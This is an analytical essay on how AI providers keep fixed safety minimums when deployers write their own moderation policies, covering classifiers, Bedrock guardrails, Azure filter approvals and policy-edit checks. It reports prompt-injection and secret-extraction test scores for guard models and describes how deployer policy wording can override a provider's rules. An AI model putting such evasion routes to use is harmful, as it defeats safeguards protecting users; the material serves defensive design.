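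OpenAI's new image classifier for child sexual abuse material could serve as *F* for a product that accepts uploads. It is free, but organisations have to apply. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), they need a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would nearly double precision. The article also reports that reviewers at fal, an early tester, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

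OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it works and where it fails. This one includes results by demographic group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are typical, the same fixed minimum protects Black children much less well. A deployer's guard that reads only text, like gpt-oss-safeguard, can't catch the images the classifier misses.

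OpenAI deserves credit for making this gap public. Other developers of these classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs do better. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that error rates help organisations set thresholds and decide when a person should review an image. Tech Policy Press counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unidentified abuse images, and Thorn's and Google's account for most of the use that platforms disclose. A blind spot in either one could therefore affect many platforms.

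The marketplace has to screen text, and fixed text classifiers make many mistakes too. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives results for a free moderation model with 13 categories, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Sexual content scored 0.950 and sexual content involving minors scored 0.872. The lowest score, 0.637, was for threatening harassment, the category that best fits a seller's death threat. Comparisons between categories are rough because those with fewer violations in the test data tend to score lower on this measure. The tests date from 2024, and a newer classifier might do much better.

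Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets the customer set the minimum. Its Bedrock service runs AI models for other companies and lets them define filters called guardrails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) explains that a company can choose one central guardrail and have Bedrock apply it to every model call in all of its accounts. Individual departments and apps can add their own guardrails, and Bedrock enforces them all. If two guardrails set the same control differently, Bedrock applies the stricter one, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*. This protects a company when one team is careless, but not when the people who set the central guardrail forget to cover threats.

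### Ranking the provider's rules above the deployer's

A provider can also put its own rules in the same prompt as the deployer's and train the guard to put the provider's rules first. The prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard can contain system, developer and user messages. OpenAI used examples in which these messages conflict to train the guard to follow the system message over the developer message, and the developer message over the user message. A hosting company could then write its fixed prohibitions in the system message, but it would have to move the deployer's policy, which is usually the system message, to the developer message.

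This design lets the provider change its minimum rules by editing text, and it needs only one call to the guard. The guard can also apply both sets of rules in context, so a provider's rule on weapons could make an exception for news reports.

But the provider's rule no longer works independently of *P*. The verdict is now *f*(*P*<sub>0</sub>, *P*, *x*), where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the provider's policy, so *P* can change the verdict even on content that *P*<sub>0</sub> prohibits. Suppose the provider prohibits threats, and the marketplace's policy ends with "Anything not listed here is allowed". The owner only meant to stop the guard from interfering with haggling, but the line contradicts the provider's rule. The output format can also cause problems. If the marketplace asks for "1 for spam or stolen goods, 0 for everything else", the guard has no correct output for a death threat.

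OpenAI tested how well the two safeguard models follow the ranking of messages, with 1 as a perfect score. In the prompt injection test, the user tries to make the model say "access granted", and the system message forbids this unless a secret condition is met. In the phrase and password tests, the user tries to trick the model into revealing something that a higher-ranking message tells it not to reveal.

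| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection, system against user | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Phrase, system against user | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Phrase, developer against user | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Password, developer against user | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

(In OpenAI's own table of phrase and password results, the heading of the last column repeats the name of the 120b safeguard. The numbers almost certainly belong to the 20b version.)

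When the developer instructed the smaller safeguard model to protect a phrase from the user, it failed more than half the time. Both safeguard models also did worse on most of these tests than the general-purpose models they came from, and OpenAI doesn't know why. The password results are far better, perhaps because models learn in training that passwords are secret. If so, models might follow a provider's rule against a familiar harm more reliably than a rule about an arbitrary phrase.

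These tests all cover conflicts between users and the levels above them. The fixed minimum depends on the model following the system message over the developer message, and OpenAI trained the models for that conflict but reports no score for it. The tests also measure whether a model says something forbidden in a chat, which is a different task from classifying content. The scores are a reason for caution, but they don't estimate how often a deployer's policy would override a provider's.

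The real figure could be better or worse. Enforcing the provider's rule should be easier when a policy merely omits threats than when a user is trying to trick the guard, because the omission doesn't contradict the rule. It is harder when the policy permits threats, because the guard has to let one rule override another. On *SafePyramid*, the larger safeguard struggled with such interactions between rules when it read a whole policy at once.

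A provider could test whether its fixed prohibitions hold by taking a few hundred messages that violate them and running each one through the guard under four deployer policies: one that prohibits the harm, one that leaves it out, one that defines it too narrowly and one that explicitly allows it. The guard should flag the same share of messages under all four.

There is also a way to keep editable provider rules without relying on the ranking, which is to call the same guard twice:

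block *x* if *G*(*P*<sub>0</sub>, *x*) = 1 or *G*(*P*, *x*) = 1.

The first call never includes the deployer's policy, so the policy can't affect that call's result, just as it can't affect a fixed classifier. This requires a second call, and because one model makes both decisions, its errors probably overlap more than those of two different classifiers. Text written to manipulate the guard could also affect both calls.

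### Loosening only with approval

Microsoft's filters for the AI models on its Azure cloud start at a default level, and customers need permission to turn them off. They cover violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, each with severity levels from safe to high. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* sets out the options:

| What the filter blocks | Who may choose it |
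| --- | --- |
| Low, medium and high severity | Anyone |
| Medium and high severity (the default) | Anyone |
| High severity only | Anyone |
| Nothing, but it still labels the content | Approved customers |
| Nothing | Approved customers |

In versions of its terms from February and December 2025, Microsoft accepted applications only from "managed" customers, those with a Microsoft account team, and said that other customers could not become managed. By June 2026, it also accepted applications from partners managed by an account team and from customers and partners in an eligible programme. Customers must apply separately to change abuse monitoring, so turning off the filters doesn't by itself end Microsoft's checks for misuse. Applicants have to select their intended use, and Microsoft has told them to expect an answer within 5 to 10 business days.

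The design protects careless deployers well, since they are unlikely to submit an application by accident. Unlike a fixed classifier, it also lets legitimate users seek an exemption, though whether they can get one depends on the eligibility rules.

In *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) describes a start-up whose work involves sensitive data. The start-up had set its filters to block only high-risk content, but one prompt still failed, even after the team removed everything that anyone might misread. It applied for modified filters, and Microsoft rejected the application with the reason "Unmanaged", which describes the start-up's relationship with Microsoft, not how risky its product is.

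In another thread, JDA (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, describes a forensic engineering firm whose AI agent searches its records of workplace accidents. Searches for forklift cases failed because the violence filter blocked the descriptions of injuries. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that standard customers can't fully disable the filter and suggested summarising the records first or using more abstract language. Either change would make the tool less useful to an engineer who needs to know exactly what happened. It is unclear how strict JDA's filter was. JDA had set it to "low", which is the strictest threshold in the options above, but the moderator treated it as the most lenient.

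Similar complaints go back further. In *Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, Garcia Munoz (2024) describes helping a non-profit build chatbots about sexual and reproductive health and finding that the non-profit couldn't apply. Elhanafy (2025) wanted an agent to recognise and respond to signs of self-harm, but the self-harm filter kept interfering even at its most lenient setting. These cases show that the problem affects organisations whose work is dealing with harm, but not how common it is, because people whose filters work have no reason to post on a support forum.

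Microsoft's Copilot uses a version of this design in which approval comes from someone closer to the user. According to Microsoft, people can turn off harmful content protection within a conversation, for example to summarise offensive material for work, but only if their administrator has enabled the option. An administrator knows far more about an employee's job than Microsoft does, but standards will vary from one administrator to another.

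On Google's cloud service, only some customers can use the setting that returns safety scores without blocking anything. This restriction does little to keep content blocked, because any developer can turn the adjustable filters off completely, and they are off by default for newer Gemini models.

Approving a written policy would be harder than approving a switch. If the harm-reduction charity edited its policy after the provider approved it, the guard would be enforcing a version the provider hadn't approved. The provider would have to approve each version or check the edits automatically.

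### Checking each edit

Providers already check settings automatically. On Azure, administrators can require minimum controls, including content filters and abuse monitoring, for every model a company runs under one subscription. Microsoft says that most users don't have permission to create these requirements and that a deployment with weaker settings doesn't count as compliant. AWS achieves something similar with its rule that the stricter setting applies.

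Software can easily compare numeric settings. If the provider's threshold for threats is 0.5, software can accept a change to a stricter 0.4 and reject a change to a looser 0.7. Comparing two written policies is much harder. The checks that follow are proposals, and none of the providers discussed here documents using them on the wording of a deployer's policy.

One proposal is that edits may only tighten protected categories. Let *H* again be the content that the fixed minimum prohibits. An edit from *P* to *P′* is acceptable if

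*G*(*P′*, *x*) = 1 whenever *G*(*P*, *x*) = 1, for every *x* in *H*.

Nobody can check every possible message. The provider could lock the text of its own rules, but a deployer can weaken a locked rule without editing it. For example, the marketplace might add a glossary that defines a threat as "a statement that the writer will kill someone", which would exclude "I'll break your legs". A ban on loosening the rules would also block the edits that deployers most need, such as the charity's exception for questions about doses, unless deployers could apply for approval.

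The provider could instead require each new policy to pass a test before it goes live. Software would run the guard with that policy on a set of messages that violate the minimum, and reject the policy if the guard misses too many. Passing with a larger set is stronger evidence. If the guard's true miss rate is *m*, it catches *n* messages in a row with probability (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *m* = 1% and *n* = 300 this is about 5%, so a perfect score on 300 messages is good evidence that the guard misses fewer than 1% of similar messages. A perfect score on 60 messages is only good evidence that it misses fewer than about 5%.

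The word "similar" matters because the policy that blocks instructions for making explosives "unless the user says they are for research" could pass a test of 300 requests if none of them mentions research. The provider therefore has to adapt the test to the policy. For each exception, the provider could add the triggering words to every test message and run the messages again. The provider would also need to keep the messages private and replace them from time to time, or deployers might adjust their policies until they pass without fixing the gap.

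Logging is the easiest check to add. The provider records who changed the policy, what they changed and how the guard's verdicts changed afterwards. If the guard flagged about 40 threats a day before an edit and three a day after it, someone should look at the edit. Logging can't prevent the first harm, but it could reduce the time a gap in the policy lasts from months to a day. It wouldn't help the marketplace, whose policy never mentioned threats, because there would be no drop to notice. The required test would catch that omission if the provider also ran it on the first version of the policy.

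### Who decides what the minimum covers

At present, the provider mostly decides which prohibitions are fixed, and providers have made different choices. Google's fixed prohibitions cover child exploitation, cyberattacks, weapons and some personal data, but developers can turn off Google's hate speech filter. Microsoft requires approval to turn off filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. A newspaper's research tool that quotes racist speeches could therefore run without the hate speech filter on Google's service, but would need approval to do so on Microsoft's. With AWS's central guardrails, each customer chooses its own minimum restrictions.

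Deployers can't always find out which rules their provider considers essential. OpenAI, for example, warns that its published teen safety policies don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards. A deployer that adopts a provider's template may therefore still lack rules the provider considers essential.

Child sexual abuse material is the easiest category to prohibit under every deployer's policy. Possessing it is a crime in most countries, each viewing harms the victim again, and almost no deployer has a legitimate reason to allow it. A fixed prohibition on threats of violence is reasonable for a marketplace, but not for a tool that moderators use to sort content. Biology and cybersecurity are harder because harmful and legitimate requests can look alike.

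When choosing which prohibitions to fix, a provider should weigh how accurately a classifier can recognise a harm as much as how serious the harm is. Deployers can't correct a fixed block's mistakes, so a category that produces many false alarms is a poor choice for one, even if the harm is grave. For such a category, the provider could send flagged content to a reviewer or require approval for weaker settings, and keep the fixed block for content it can identify reliably.

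An average false positive rate also doesn't show which customers are affected. A provider might have 1,000 customers that send equal numbers of harmless messages. If its fixed filter blocks every message from five of them and none from the others, its false positive rate is 0.5%, the same as in the first example. The filter would look good to the provider, but the product wouldn't work for those five businesses. They would probably be firms like JDA's, whose ordinary records look like violations.

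Providers could find these customers by publishing error rates for different fields, or by looking for accounts with unusually many blocks. They could also judge applications by what the product does. JDA's firm could submit a sample of its accident records, and Microsoft could test the violence filter on them. If most of the blocks were mistakes, Microsoft could relax that one filter for the firm's search tool and leave the other three in place.
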